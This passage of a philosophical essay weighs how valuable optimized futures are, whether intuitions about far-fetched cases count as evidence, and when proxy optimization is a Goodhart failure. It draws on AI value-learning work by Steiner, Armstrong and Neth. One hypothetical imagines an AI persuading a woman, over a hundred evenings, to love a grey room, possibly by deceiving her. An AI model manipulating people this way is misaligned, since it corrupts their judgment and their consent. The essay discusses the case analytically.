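Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) worry that readers are too easily pleased by utopias. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Nature flourishes, and there is very little suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this world could fall far short of what was possible.

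They use gambles to make "far short" precise. Extinction is worth 0, and a best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. A future is worth 0.4 if it is as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of a best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. Futures worth more than 0.5 are "mostly great". In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025) admit that their intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. (Finm is Moorhouse's username.) By those intuitions, the common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1. They think the intuitions are mistaken and give two arguments.

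The first is that a single mistake could destroy most of a future's value. Its people might adopt the wrong theory of well-being, mistreat digital minds, or fill the universe with identical lives when variety matters. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, models this by multiplying factors together. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034. In this model, about one future in 1,300 is mostly great.

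These figures depend on how low each factor can go. If each ranged from 0.8 to 1, the average product would be about 0.59, and most futures would be mostly great. The model therefore shows that the target is small only if there is an independent reason to think that, for example, a world lacking variety loses nearly all of its value rather than a fifth. People's judgments on the copied populations don't provide that reason. Moorhouse also points out that the factors may rise and fall together. If all five always had the same value, the average product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though no single factor had improved.

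The second argument concerns scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way achieves only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Using every reachable galaxy would not be enough to achieve most of that value either, since the best use of matter is probably far better than most other good uses. A total hedonist, for instance, would want hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

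Someone could reply that happy galaxies add less and less value as their number grows, up to some ceiling. Forethought's answer is that most such views are demanding too. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilizations, humanity's share is so small that doubling it still nearly doubles its value. If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how the view combines the good things g with the bad things b. Let v be a function that levels off as its input grows:

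- If the value is v(g) + v(−b), more good things soon stop helping, but the first bad things count in full. A civilization spread over 10²² stars could then fail to be mostly great because one part in 10²² of it was bad.
- If the value is v(g − b), a few bad things do little harm. But when goods and bads cancel out across millions of galaxies, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the whole future mostly great.

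One commenter proposes multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, so that one more happy star system hardly changes the total. MacAskill agrees that this removes the second oddity. He objects that the value of one region would then depend on what happens in others, and that the view would probably favour early extinction, because it would limit how good a future could be but not how bad.

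According to these arguments, anyone content with the common-sense utopia has to accept some strange consequence about scale or about mixtures of good and bad. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also accept something strange, that a wonderful world for a hundred billion people could be less valuable than a small chance of something better and a large chance of nothing. Their argument also assumes that any two futures can be ranked, which they call a very substantive assumption. Someone who finds the common-sense utopia and a galaxy of hedonium incomparable has no single scale on which either could score close to 0 or 1.

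Carl Shulman objects that if value is the product of many fragile factors, people who fix one will still get most of the others wrong, so they should concentrate on the possibility that the future is less fragile. MacAskill replies that this is true of a hundred factors but perhaps not of five. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), a commenter would rather improve the ship than sail for an island it will probably miss. Moorhouse hopes that the two aims mostly recommend the same actions. He also warns against treating a future with a tiny score as barren, because the joy and freedom in it would be real.

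Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to ranking distant futures at all. It cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that if knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will learn tomorrow. Anyone who ranks futures must therefore assume a lot about what the people living in them will discover and come to value. This is a reason to distrust detailed rankings, but we can still judge that a future of universal agony would be worse than the common-sense utopia.

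### When people can be fitted to any world

*Better Futures* points out that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances, so waiting to ask the inhabitants might not settle whether their world is good. Philosophers don't generally oppose altering human beings as such. In the PhilPapers survey, 64% of 1,059 respondents considered human genetic engineering permissible and 19% impermissible, though the question didn't distinguish preventing a disease from redesigning what people enjoy.

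Suppose an optimizer can build one of two worlds and alter people to suit either one. In one world, people compete in an endless tournament, and in the other, they sit in a waiting room. These invented figures are their satisfaction ratings out of 10.

| World | People as they are now | People fitted to the tournament | People fitted to the waiting room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless tournament | 6 | 10 | 2 |
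| Waiting room | 1 | 2 | 10 |

With people as they are now, satisfaction is some evidence that the tournament is better. If the optimizer can also choose the people, both worlds can reach 10, so satisfaction is no longer evidence that either is better, and the optimizer has no reason to choose the tournament. If the waiting room takes fewer resources, the optimizer will build that and fill it with more people. The same would be true of any two worlds to which people could be fully fitted.

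The optimizer could judge every world by human nature as it is now, which favours the tournament by 6 to 1. But this standard would also count against music that people today can't follow, or friendships closer than they can sustain. Moorhouse contrasts people who think a great future must carry on recognizably human values with people who think it must differ radically from humanity today. Only the first group would accept this standard. Averaging over all possible natures doesn't help, because for every nature that would make people love the tournament, an engineer could design one that would make them hate it.

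Someone who thinks that certain activities are good whether or not anyone enjoys them can still prefer the tournament. But she has to say which activities those are, and much of her evidence comes from watching what people find satisfying over a lifetime. People fitted to the waiting room would say just as sincerely that waiting satisfies them, so the same kind of evidence would also support waiting.

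A more cautious optimizer could leave people able to be dissatisfied, so that their complaints would still be evidence about their world. They might be happy by temperament but still notice when a game was pointless or a friend was false. However, the optimizer would have to decide what people could still dislike. If it left out the ability to mind waiting, nobody would complain about having to wait, and the lack of complaints would not be evidence that waiting was harmless.

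## Are intuitions about far-fetched cases evidence about value?

If an optimizer can make people satisfied with any world, their satisfaction is no evidence about which world is better. The main evidence left is the judgment of people today, who have to judge such worlds from a description. Philosophers call an immediate judgment about a described case an "intuition" and disagree about how far to trust it. In a PhilPapers survey question about which philosophical methods are the most useful or important, 49% of 1,733 respondents accepted or leaned towards intuition-based philosophy, and 29% rejected it or leaned against it.

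### The argument from reliability

The case against trusting these judgments goes roughly as follows:

1. A judgment is evidence only if the capacity that produced it is reliable for cases of that kind.
2. Such a capacity becomes reliable through experience of similar cases, or through feedback that corrects mistakes.
3. Far-fetched cases offer neither.
4. So people's judgments on far-fetched cases carry little weight.

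Someone who calls a galaxy of hedonium worthless will never find out whether they were right, so they can't improve their judgment the way a weather forecaster can, by checking each prediction against the next day's weather.

But ordinary moral judgments don't get this kind of feedback either, since nothing that happens after a theft shows that stealing is wrong. If step 2 requires such feedback, it undermines nearly all moral judgment. The sceptic could instead require only relevant experience, such as having been in pain, lost a friend or discovered a lie. Judgments about some far-fetched cases would meet that requirement. Nobody has seen a world in which everyone is in agony, but anyone who has been in pain knows enough to judge it worse than a world in which everyone is well. A judgment about a strange world seems to deserve more weight if it depends on something familiar, such as being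 deceived, than if it depends on something nobody has experienced, such as being 0.85 of a mind.

Experience doesn't guarantee reliable intuitions either. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) cites a study of the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Doctors' preferences, like patients', varied markedly depending on whether the researchers gave the chances of dying or of surviving.

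### Missing background and distracting details

In *Real People* (1988), the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argues against using imaginary cases to study personal identity. She holds that thought experiments in science work because the scientist can say what stays the same. But when a philosopher imagines people who split in two like amoebae, readers know too little about the rest of that world to say what would follow. They don't know, for example, how often people split, whether anyone can predict it, or what has become of marriage, property and punishment.

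The same complaint applies to cases about copied minds, since one reader may picture a million copies as prisoners in a server and another may picture them as citizens with jobs. An author can fill in such details, as Nozick did when he retold his story fifteen years later, but each new detail gives readers something else to react to. Hedonium has almost no background for an author to leave out, but hardly anyone can imagine what being hedonium would be like.

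Edouard Machery's *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) identifies three features of philosophical cases that disturb judgment. The situations are unusual, they separate properties that normally go together, and irrelevant details of the story influence people's reactions. Machery concludes that philosophers should mostly suspend judgment about such cases. The experience machine has all three features. A writer can leave out the tank and the electrodes but must still separate pleasure from reality, because the case is designed to do that.

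### Debunking judgments by their origin

Other critics make debunking arguments, which claim that some process caused people to make a judgment and would have done so whether or not the judgment was true. If so, the fact that people make the judgment is no evidence for it.

In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Peter Singer discusses a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people would divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Among philosophers who answered the PhilPapers survey, 63% would divert the trolley and only 22% would push the man. Singer thinks people inherited a strong aversion to pushing but none to throwing switches, because our ancestors lived in small groups where violence meant hitting or pushing someone within reach. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing existed a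 million years ago.

The psychologist Joshua Greene compares emotional reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for typical pictures. His *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) argues that it would be a miracle if these reactions also worked well for problems that neither evolution nor culture nor personal experience had prepared people for. He thinks people should rely on slower reasoning for such unfamiliar problems, and choosing between optimized worlds is among the least familiar.

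Greene links automatic reactions with refusing to sacrifice one person to save more people, and reasoning with saving the larger number. The evidence for this is mixed, according to *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021). In one experiment, people judged dilemmas while watching for the number 5 in a stream of digits. The distraction slowed their decisions to save the larger number but didn't make those decisions less common. Another study reported that people were more willing to sacrifice one person after doing puzzles that encourage reflection, but a replication with 729 people found no significant effect.

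It is also hard to use debunking arguments against only one side. Evolution explains why people think pain is bad and pleasure good, because animals that enjoyed injuries would have left few descendants. A hedonist who debunks people's attachment to reality has to explain why her own belief that pleasure is good isn't debunked too. Singer answers that some principles rest on reason, such as the principle that everyone's good counts equally. But that principle doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in, so it doesn't help us choose between a real life and a pleasant life in a tank.

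### Order and wording effects in professional philosophers

Some philosophers replied to early experiments on laypeople with the "expertise defence", which holds that trained philosophers judge better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* suggests that this reply may only delay the problem, since researchers could easily run the same tests on philosophers. Tobia et al. point out that the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better.

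Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases changed philosophers' moral judgments about as much as it changed those of two comparison groups. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they looked for conditions that would reduce this effect, recruiting 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Turning the trolley was rated 3.2 on average when that case came first and 4.2 when it came after a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the trolley's path. The average rating for pushing or dropping the person changed much less, from 5.5 when that case came first to 5.2 when it came second.

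Among the philosophers who were professors specializing in ethics, 26% gave the two ways of killing the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56% did so when it came second.

The same participants chose between two plans for a disaster, one that would save a fixed number of people and one that was a gamble with the same expected result. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman described the outcomes as deaths, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble. When they described the same outcomes as lives saved, 32% did. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

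Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took roughly twice as long over the trolley cases as the other participants did, but order and wording affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had a stable opinion, were affected no less. These subgroups were small, so a modest benefit of expertise could have gone undetected.

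The results are strong evidence against the view that training protects philosophers from such effects. They are weaker evidence that strangeness causes the effects, since one of the largest in the study came from a choice between two rescue plans that a health official might really face. To support the argument from reliability, researchers would have to show that people judge strange cases less reliably than ordinary ones.

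### Stability across groups and situations

Knobe expected intuitions to vary widely between cultures and situations, and was surprised by how little they did. In one large study, people in many countries read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens. 47% thought its inhabitants could have free will and 53% thought they couldn't, with no significant difference between world regions. Another group of researchers examined 14 cases in which men and women might be expected to disagree, and found a difference in only one.

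Temporary feelings seem to have little effect either. A review of 51 studies with 5,102 participants examined whether disgust makes people judge others more harshly. To induce disgust, the experimenters used foul smells, dirty desks and a video of a woman vomiting. After the reviewers corrected for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results), the average effect was practically zero.

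Stich and Machery's *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2023) calls an earlier version of Knobe's account seriously mistaken. It identifies 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report demographic differences. According to a summary by the blogger Stephen Downes, Knobe answers that many of these studies concern personality or cognitive style. He accepts that such differences exist. In the free will study, 42% of people with the lowest score on a test of reflectiveness thought free will impossible in that universe, compared with 63% of those with the highest.

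Knobe's findings are compatible with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's, partly because he calls intuitions "unstable" only when answers to exactly the same question vary between groups or situations. If people's answers change with the wording, he calls their intuitions inconsistent. The philosophers who gambled over deaths but not over lives saved were inconsistent in this sense. Researchers have found similar wording effects in many cultures, so the inconsistency is stable in his sense.

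On The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe gives an example from his own thinking about luck. He thinks that someone whose behaviour causes no harm deserves little blame, that someone who behaves the same way but causes harm deserves a lot, and that the outcome alone can't affect what anyone deserves. He has all three intuitions in every situation, but they can't all be true.

Order effects count as instability in Knobe's sense. He accepts that they occur in trolley problems, but only in specific cases. An early study had found one when it asked participants whether the fictional Mr Truetemp knows the temperature. A device in his head gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, but he doesn't know why he has them. In a replication with 1,626 people, the answers were almost the same whichever case participants had read before.

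Agreement between groups doesn't make a judgment reliable. The Moon looks larger near the horizon to people all over the world, but it isn't. If there is one right answer about free will in the imaginary universe, roughly half the people in every region have it wrong.

As with the uploads' testimony, shared mistakes limit how much evidence a large majority adds. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of correctly saying which of two worlds is better. One person's verdict then multiplies the odds in favour of that world by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If ten people make their mistakes independently and all agree, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If all ten are bound to make the same mistakes, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

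### Judgment without a special faculty

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson denies that philosophers rely on a special faculty of intuition. A cook who asks herself whether the sauce would have burned if she had left the kitchen uses her imagination and general knowledge to judge something that never happened. Williamson thinks philosophers do the same with imaginary cases, so a general distrust of their judgments would extend to everyday reasoning. However, the comparison helps only where we have relevant general knowledge, as the cook does from having seen sauces burn.

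Herman Cappelen's *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012) argues that philosophers seldom rely on intuitions and instead give reasons for their claims. Nozick, for instance, argues that people want to do things as well as experience doing them. On this view, critics should examine his reasons instead of counting how many people share his reaction. But someone who thinks only the experience of doing things is valuable will want a reason to accept Nozick's claim, and it is hard to find one that doesn't appeal to another judgment about value.

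Frances Kamm defends judgments about very intricate cases. In one of her cases, a trolley is heading for five people seated on a giant turntable. A bystander can turn the table to move them out of the way, but this will start a rockslide that kills someone else. Kamm changes one detail at a time to look for the principle behind her reactions. Someone who works through many variants can also notice when one reaction fits badly with the rest.

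Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results raise a difficulty for this method, since the cases a philosopher happens to consider may influence which principle she accepts. They asked philosophers whether harming one person to help several is better or worse if done face to face. Of those who had read about dropping a man through a trapdoor, 32% said the face-to-face harm was morally better, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing him. The evidence on principles is mixed. In 2012, the order of the cases changed philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means as worse than harming someone as a side effect. In 2015, support was 59% with one order and 62% with the other, a difference that chance could easily explain.

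### Extreme cases as laboratory experiments

Defenders of extreme cases also compare them to laboratory experiments. A physicist drops a feather in a vacuum to study gravity without air resistance. In the same way, the experience machine removes contact with reality so that people can judge pleasure by itself.

The physicist can apply her result outdoors because she knows how forces combine. Air resistance adds a second force and leaves gravity unchanged. But some things change when they combine. Sodium reacts violently with water and chlorine is a poisonous gas, so someone who had studied them only separately would be badly wrong about table salt, which is a compound of the two.

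How much a feature adds to the value of a situation might depend on what else is present, so a thought experiment that isolates the feature might not show what it contributes in other cases. G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), recommended judging a thing's value by imagining that it existed alone. But he also held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Shelly Kagan's *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) criticizes the assumption that a factor that matters in one pair of cases must make the same difference in every other pair.

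If the value of a life is a sum with a separate term for each factor, removing everything else leaves a factor's value unchanged. Let p be the pleasure in a life, and let r be 1 if the life is real and 0 if it takes place in a machine. If the value is f(p) + g(r), reality adds g(1) − g(0) however much pleasure there is. In an invented example, the value is p + 4r under a sum rule and p × (1 + 0.5r) under a product rule, so reality adds 4 under the first and 0.5p under the second.

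| Life | Sum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, pleasure 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Real, pleasure 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Machine, pleasure 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Real, pleasure 100 | 104 | 150 |

At a pleasure level of 8, reality adds 4 under both rules, so comparing equally pleasant lives at that level can't show which rule a person follows. But an optimizer choosing between the last two lives should pick the machine under the sum rule and reality under the product rule. People could compare lives at several levels of pleasure to see whether reality always adds the same amount, but only at levels they can imagine.

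Weijers draws on research suggesting that people form intuitions by unconsciously matching a new situation to the most similar ones they remember. Readers can therefore react to details that a thought experiment leaves out. For example, a reader who has never seen an experience machine may draw on memories of hospitals and video games. Unrealistic stipulations make this worse if they contradict what the reader has learned, such as that machines break. Weijers's account gives a plausible reason to distrust cases with very little detail, but it doesn't measure how far they mislead people.

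### Ways to correct the judgments

Philosophers have several methods for reducing such errors. Each removes one distortion and may add another.

| Method | What it removes | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal test | Unexplained preference for the present level of something | A presumption in favour of change |
| Double reversal test | Objections based only on the cost of changing | A wish to be consistent with the previous answer |
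| Choosing for a stranger | Attachment to one's own life | Less concern for what the stranger would lose |
| Lives equal except for one factor | Trade-offs with other goods | Preferences too weak to matter when anything is at stake |
| Checking that people accept the stipulations | Answers about some other case | A sample of people who are comfortable with strange stories |

Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test for status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. The test has four steps:

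1. Ask her whether lowering intelligence would also be bad.
2. If she says yes, she is treating the present level as a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse.
3. Only a few points on a long scale are local optima, so it would be surprising if the present level happened to be one.
4. Ask her to explain why it is. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

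Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer things as they are. Evolution has probably kept the human heart close to the right size for the body. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit.

The double reversal test allows for such costs. Bostrom and Ord describe a chemical that has entered the water supply. With invented scores for average intelligence, their example works like this:

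1. The chemical is about to reduce the average from 100 to 95. Scientists have a safe, permanent therapy that adds 5 points, and people agree to use it, so the average stays at 100.
2. Years later the chemical starts to disappear. Unless somebody intervenes, the average will rise to 105.
3. Hardly anyone would poison the water again to keep it at 100, so people apparently think that 105 is better, even after allowing for the costs of the change.
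4. Giving the therapy to people whom nothing had poisoned would also raise the average from 100 to 105. There is therefore a strong case for doing that too.

The test works because "status quo" can mean either the present level or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Keeping the present level requires the therapy when the chemical arrives, and leaving things alone when the chemical disappears means accepting the higher score.

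Both tests are less useful for extreme worlds. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, because a long stretch of a scale is more likely to contain an optimum than a short one. Someone who opposes any small change to the amount of pleasure in human lives has to explain why the current amount is best, but someone who opposes multiplying it by a million can say that the best amount is somewhere in between. The tests also apply only to quantities that can go up or down, and they concern only consequences, so they don't address objections to how the optimizer brings about a change.

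The questions in the double reversal test come in a fixed order, which is a weakness given the trolley results. A person who has just approved the therapy may let the average rise to 105 partly to be consistent. Researchers could check this by asking different people about each stage.

Choosing for a stranger can itself distort people's judgments. Tobia and his colleagues found that both philosophers and laypeople judged some moral cases differently depending on whether the story was about themselves or someone else. The effect was about equally large in the two groups but went in opposite directions. When Weijers asked people to choose for Boris, some of the change in their answers may therefore have come from choosing for someone else rather than from the status quo.

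Excluding people who doubt a thought experiment's stipulations can reverse the result. Suppose 60 of 100 people refuse a machine and 40 accept it, but 30 of those who refuse and 5 of those who accept believed it might break. Without these 35 people, acceptance leads by 35 to 30. But people who distrust machines may also care more about reality. If so, excluding them would make reality look less important than it is to the whole group. A better check is to give a randomly chosen half of the participants extra assurance that the machine can't fail, then compare the two halves without excluding anyone.

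Rowland combined several of these methods in his equal-pleasure version of Boris's choice. Each method may distort intuitions in its own way, so a verdict deserves more weight if it also appears in experiments that use different methods.

### Discarding judgments on both sides

A sceptic might still discard every judgment about far-fetched worlds. That would rule out people's horror at a galaxy of hedonium as evidence against it, but also anyone's enthusiasm as evidence for it, since the enthusiasts have no more experience of such a galaxy than the people it horrifies.

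The argument for hedonium assumes that pleasure is the only good and that more pleasure keeps adding value at the same rate. A supporter may answer that she relies only on ordinary judgments, such as that pleasure is good and headaches are bad, but judgments about ordinary lives can't establish either claim.

She could also say that biases such as attachment to the status quo affect only the people who reject her world. But Bostrom and Ord point out that critics of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias in favour of the new. People who look for errors only in their opponents' judgments become more confident without learning anything about the world in question. An optimizer that dismissed all objections to hedonium as unreliable would still need a reason to build it.

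## Which of these futures are Goodhart failures

Calling a galaxy of hedonium a Goodhart failure also takes an argument, because the critic has to say what the optimizer's proxy stood for. This is easy with exam scores, which the school used as a proxy for knowledge. But a hedonist and an objective-list theorist can agree about every circuit in the galaxy and still disagree about whether a pleasure meter measures value itself or only a proxy for it. If nothing settles their dispute, the question of whether the galaxy is a Goodhart failure also seems to have no answer.

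### Comparing inferred values with each other

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays about AI systems that learn human values, Charlie Steiner tries to do without a true standard. He argues that people have no true values for an observer to discover. A person is a physical system, and anyone who infers her preferences has to decide which parts of the system count as her, what to do when she says different things at different times, and how to extend the result to situations she has never faced. Different decisions give different values, and even the exact state of her brain would not show which decisions are right.

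Someone who says she likes dancing is describing her day as a series of activities, but when she says she likes the taste of sugar, she is describing a sensation that lasts a few seconds. An optimizer that relied only on the second description might keep her at home eating sugar forever.

Steiner calls the usual picture, which compares a proxy with true values, "Absolute Goodhart". In his alternative, "Relative Goodhart", we can only compare one set of inferred values with other reasonable sets. A world goes wrong when one way of modelling people rates it very highly and other ways rate it badly. *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay in the series, lists the kinds of bad behaviour that this account directs attention to:

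- modelling people in ways they object to
- resolving conflicts between models in ways people dislike, such as settling every moral dilemma in favour of the answer that produces more paperclips
- pushing the world to a point where it no longer works to model people as having preferences at all.

Steiner illustrates the danger with ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an optimizer that averages the models will serve the strange meal over an ordinary one that all ten rate 8. Averaging would be sensible if exactly one model were correct and each were equally likely to be that one. Steiner thinks no model is the correct one, so he can give more weight to the pessimistic ratings. An optimizer that used only the lowest rating for each meal would serve the ordinary meal, because its lowest rating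 is 8 and the strange meal's is 2.

Steiner bases this caution on people's preferences about how others should model them, and thinks it needs no deeper justification. He accepts the circularity that an optimizer also needs a model to infer those preferences. He also claims that no wonderful but indescribable world exists among the extreme ones, where the models disagree. His argument doesn't support a claim that strong, because the disagreement shows only that we can't rely on any single model there. Some of those worlds could still be good.

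### Objections to the relative account

One commenter on the essays argues that Goodhart's law doesn't need true values to exist. He treats it as an impossibility result, which is stronger when its assumptions are more favourable. If optimizing a proxy is dangerous even when there is a correct answer to aim at, it can hardly be safe when there is none. He also says that Steiner's list of difficulties shows only that true values would be hard to find. Steiner replies that he is questioning the assumption that we can judge an AI by comparing its results with people's actual utility function, and that we need a way to talk about misalignment without that assumption. The two positions are compatible, because the commenter is explaining why optimizers are dangerous in general and Steiner is asking what would make a particular outcome bad.

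Another commenter sees no problem in preferences that vary with circumstances. He might prefer apples in the ancestral environment, crisps in the modern one, and wafers that trigger artificial bliss in a transhuman one. An optimizer could check where he is before feeding him, and move him to whichever environment he prefers. If his favourite environment depends on where he already is, he considers that an ordinary inconsistency, like wanting an orange whenever he has an apple and an apple whenever he has an orange. Steiner answers that people don't have coherent preferences even within a single environment. The inconsistency of the woman in the grey room also isn't ordinary if the optimizer can choose which of her selves answers.

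A third objection is that every available future may be unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies, so staying where the models agree isn't always possible. Steiner's critic accepts that worlds chosen because they produce strange evaluations are a special danger. An optimizer picks the waiting room because the people it designs will rate it 10, whereas a city with new kinds of transport is only incidentally unfamiliar.

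### Failure without a complete scale of value

People can agree that an outcome is a failure without agreeing on how much everything is worth. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* starts from a model in which a world has several features, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only some of the features. Maximizing the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on it could raise the proxy instead.

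This isn't always bad, since the omitted features might be worthless. Neth therefore adds a condition called Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible world where that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. If the condition holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. The condition requires only a ranking of worlds from better to worse, which can leave some pairs unranked.

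In Neth's example, the features are happiness x and beauty y, and the possible worlds are those where neither is negative and 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing it moves the world from (3, 3) to about (4.25, 0). If the value of a world is x + y, this move lowers the value from 6 to about 4.25.

Now suppose people disagree about how much happiness matters, so each person values a world at wx + y, with a different weight w. The starting world is worth 3w + 3 and the final one about 4.25w, so the change is a loss whenever w is below about 2.4. People with weights from 0.5 to 2 would all call the result a failure. Someone with a weight of 3 would call it an improvement, from 12 to about 12.75.

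Anyone who calls one of these futures a failure also has to say whether they are comparing it with the starting world or with the best possible one. If the world starts at (2, 2) and happiness and beauty count equally, maximizing happiness raises its value from 4 to 4.25, which is an improvement but well short of the best possible value, about 6.64.

### Four grounds for calling a future a failure

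Let a "reading" be a way of ranking worlds that fits most of people's firm judgments about ordinary lives. A reading is reasonable if some people still accept it after seeing what it implies about extreme worlds. There are then four grounds on which a critic could call a future a failure:

- Every reasonable reading condemns it.
- Some reasonable readings condemn it, and others don't.
- The optimizer deceived or altered the people who would judge it.
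- It closes off later correction.

The table shows how they apply to one version of each case. Unless an entry says otherwise, the comparison is with life continuing as it is. The second column covers the grounds about readings.

| Future | Readings that condemn it | Judges deceived or altered | Closes off correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimizer puts everyone into experience machines for life while they sleep | Some | Yes | Yes |
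| Hedonium that really feels pleasure replaces everyone | Some | No judges left | Yes |
| Copies of one excellent life fill an empty galaxy | None compared with emptiness, some compared with varied lives | No | Largely |
| A healthy woman who knows the arguments chooses destructive uploading | Some | No | Yes, for her |
| Everyone uploads, and the emulations feel nothing | All, or nearly all | No judges left | Yes |
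| An AI talks a woman into loving the grey room over a hundred evenings | Some | Disputed | Partly |
| Robots love doing laundry and are free to leave | Some | Disputed | No |
| People redesigned to enjoy waiting live in a waiting room | Some | Yes | Yes |
| A common-sense utopia keeps human nature as it is and can still change course | None | No | No |

Only the unconscious society is a clear Goodhart failure on the first ground. It would score well on reports of satisfaction but contain nothing that hedonists, most desire theorists or objective-list theorists hoped those reports indicated.

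The entry for hedonium depends on whether hedonism counts as reasonable. It does by the definition above, because its defenders have seen where it leads and still accept it. A critic whose stricter standard excluded hedonism would change the entry from "some" to "all". Whoever decides which readings are reasonable can therefore decide many of the entries in advance, and an optimizer's designers might do this without noticing. If hedonium's circuits turned out to feel nothing, hedonists would object to it too, and the entry would no longer depend on whether hedonism is reasonable.

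On the third ground, the grey room is difficult because the woman agreed to every conversation. If the AI planned the result from the start and kept it from her, it deceived her. If it only answered her questions each evening and neither of them foresaw the result, she changed much as people change through long friendships. Two versions of the case could therefore differ on this ground even if their transcripts were identical.

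The robots never had other desires, so nobody altered them. But their makers chose the desires they have, so their approval is no better as evidence than an altered person's would be. The third ground thus combines a wrong done to someone with a loss of evidence that the world is good, and only the loss of evidence clearly applies to the robots. That loss isn't evidence that their world is bad, since people made to approve of their world might happen to live in an excellent one.

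Making mistakes impossible to correct doesn't by itself make a world bad either. How much it matters depends on how likely people are to find a mistake and how many would have to live with it. The woman who uploads risks one life on her own judgment, whereas an optimizer that uploads everyone leaves nobody outside to reverse the decision.

Correction also requires people who can recognize a mistake. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that loses 1 point for each turn it takes to cross a grid and 100 points for running over a baby. The robot infers that about one in six of the other objects also matters, at a tenth of the baby's value. A nine-turn route that crushes two unknown objects then has an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. People keep raising their estimate of how many objects matter, from one in twelve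 to one in nine and then one in six. The robot notices the pattern, raises its own estimate to one in three, and chooses a route that crushes only one object.

The robot can improve because people who see a crushed vase realize they wanted it whole, but people redesigned to enjoy waiting would never have such a realization.

The common-sense utopia is the only one of these futures that we have no grounds to condemn, as long as we compare it with life as it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could be worth a small fraction of the best feasible future. Compared with that future, it would be a failure on some readings, but so would nearly every world, including ones that no optimizer had touched. So falling short of the best feasible future isn't enough to show that someone optimized the wrong thing.

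### Whether reflection would supply the missing verdicts

Most of the entries about readings are "some". It is natural to ask what people would think if they knew more and had longer to consider the question. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI should work this out and act on it. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes his definition, which describes what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wanted to be and had grown up further together. The proposal covers only wishes that converge as the AI extrapolates them. It might well confirm that a society without consciousness would be worthless, but it would give no verdict on hedonium if hedonists and their critics continued to disagree.

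*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* doubts that people with very different lives would converge. It contrasts a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting and becoming chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game will eventually die out. This shows that people start out caring about very different things, but not that the differences would last, since the hunter-gatherer might find the game fascinating if he learned about it.

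According to *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, the more an AI extrapolates people's wishes, the harder they are to make coherent, because people differ more in who they wish they were than in what they want day to day. The essay proposes combining everyone's present wishes first, then extrapolating the result. If the order affects the outcome, someone has to choose it before reflection begins.

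Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, considers three ways to make such choices, and finds problems with each:

1. The procedure could be the same for everyone, such as giving people full information. But someone who doesn't know how to weigh two things she values for their own sake may still not know when she has all the facts.
2. Each person could use the procedure she now favours. But she may be torn between procedures, and she could no longer discover that her favourite was a mistake.
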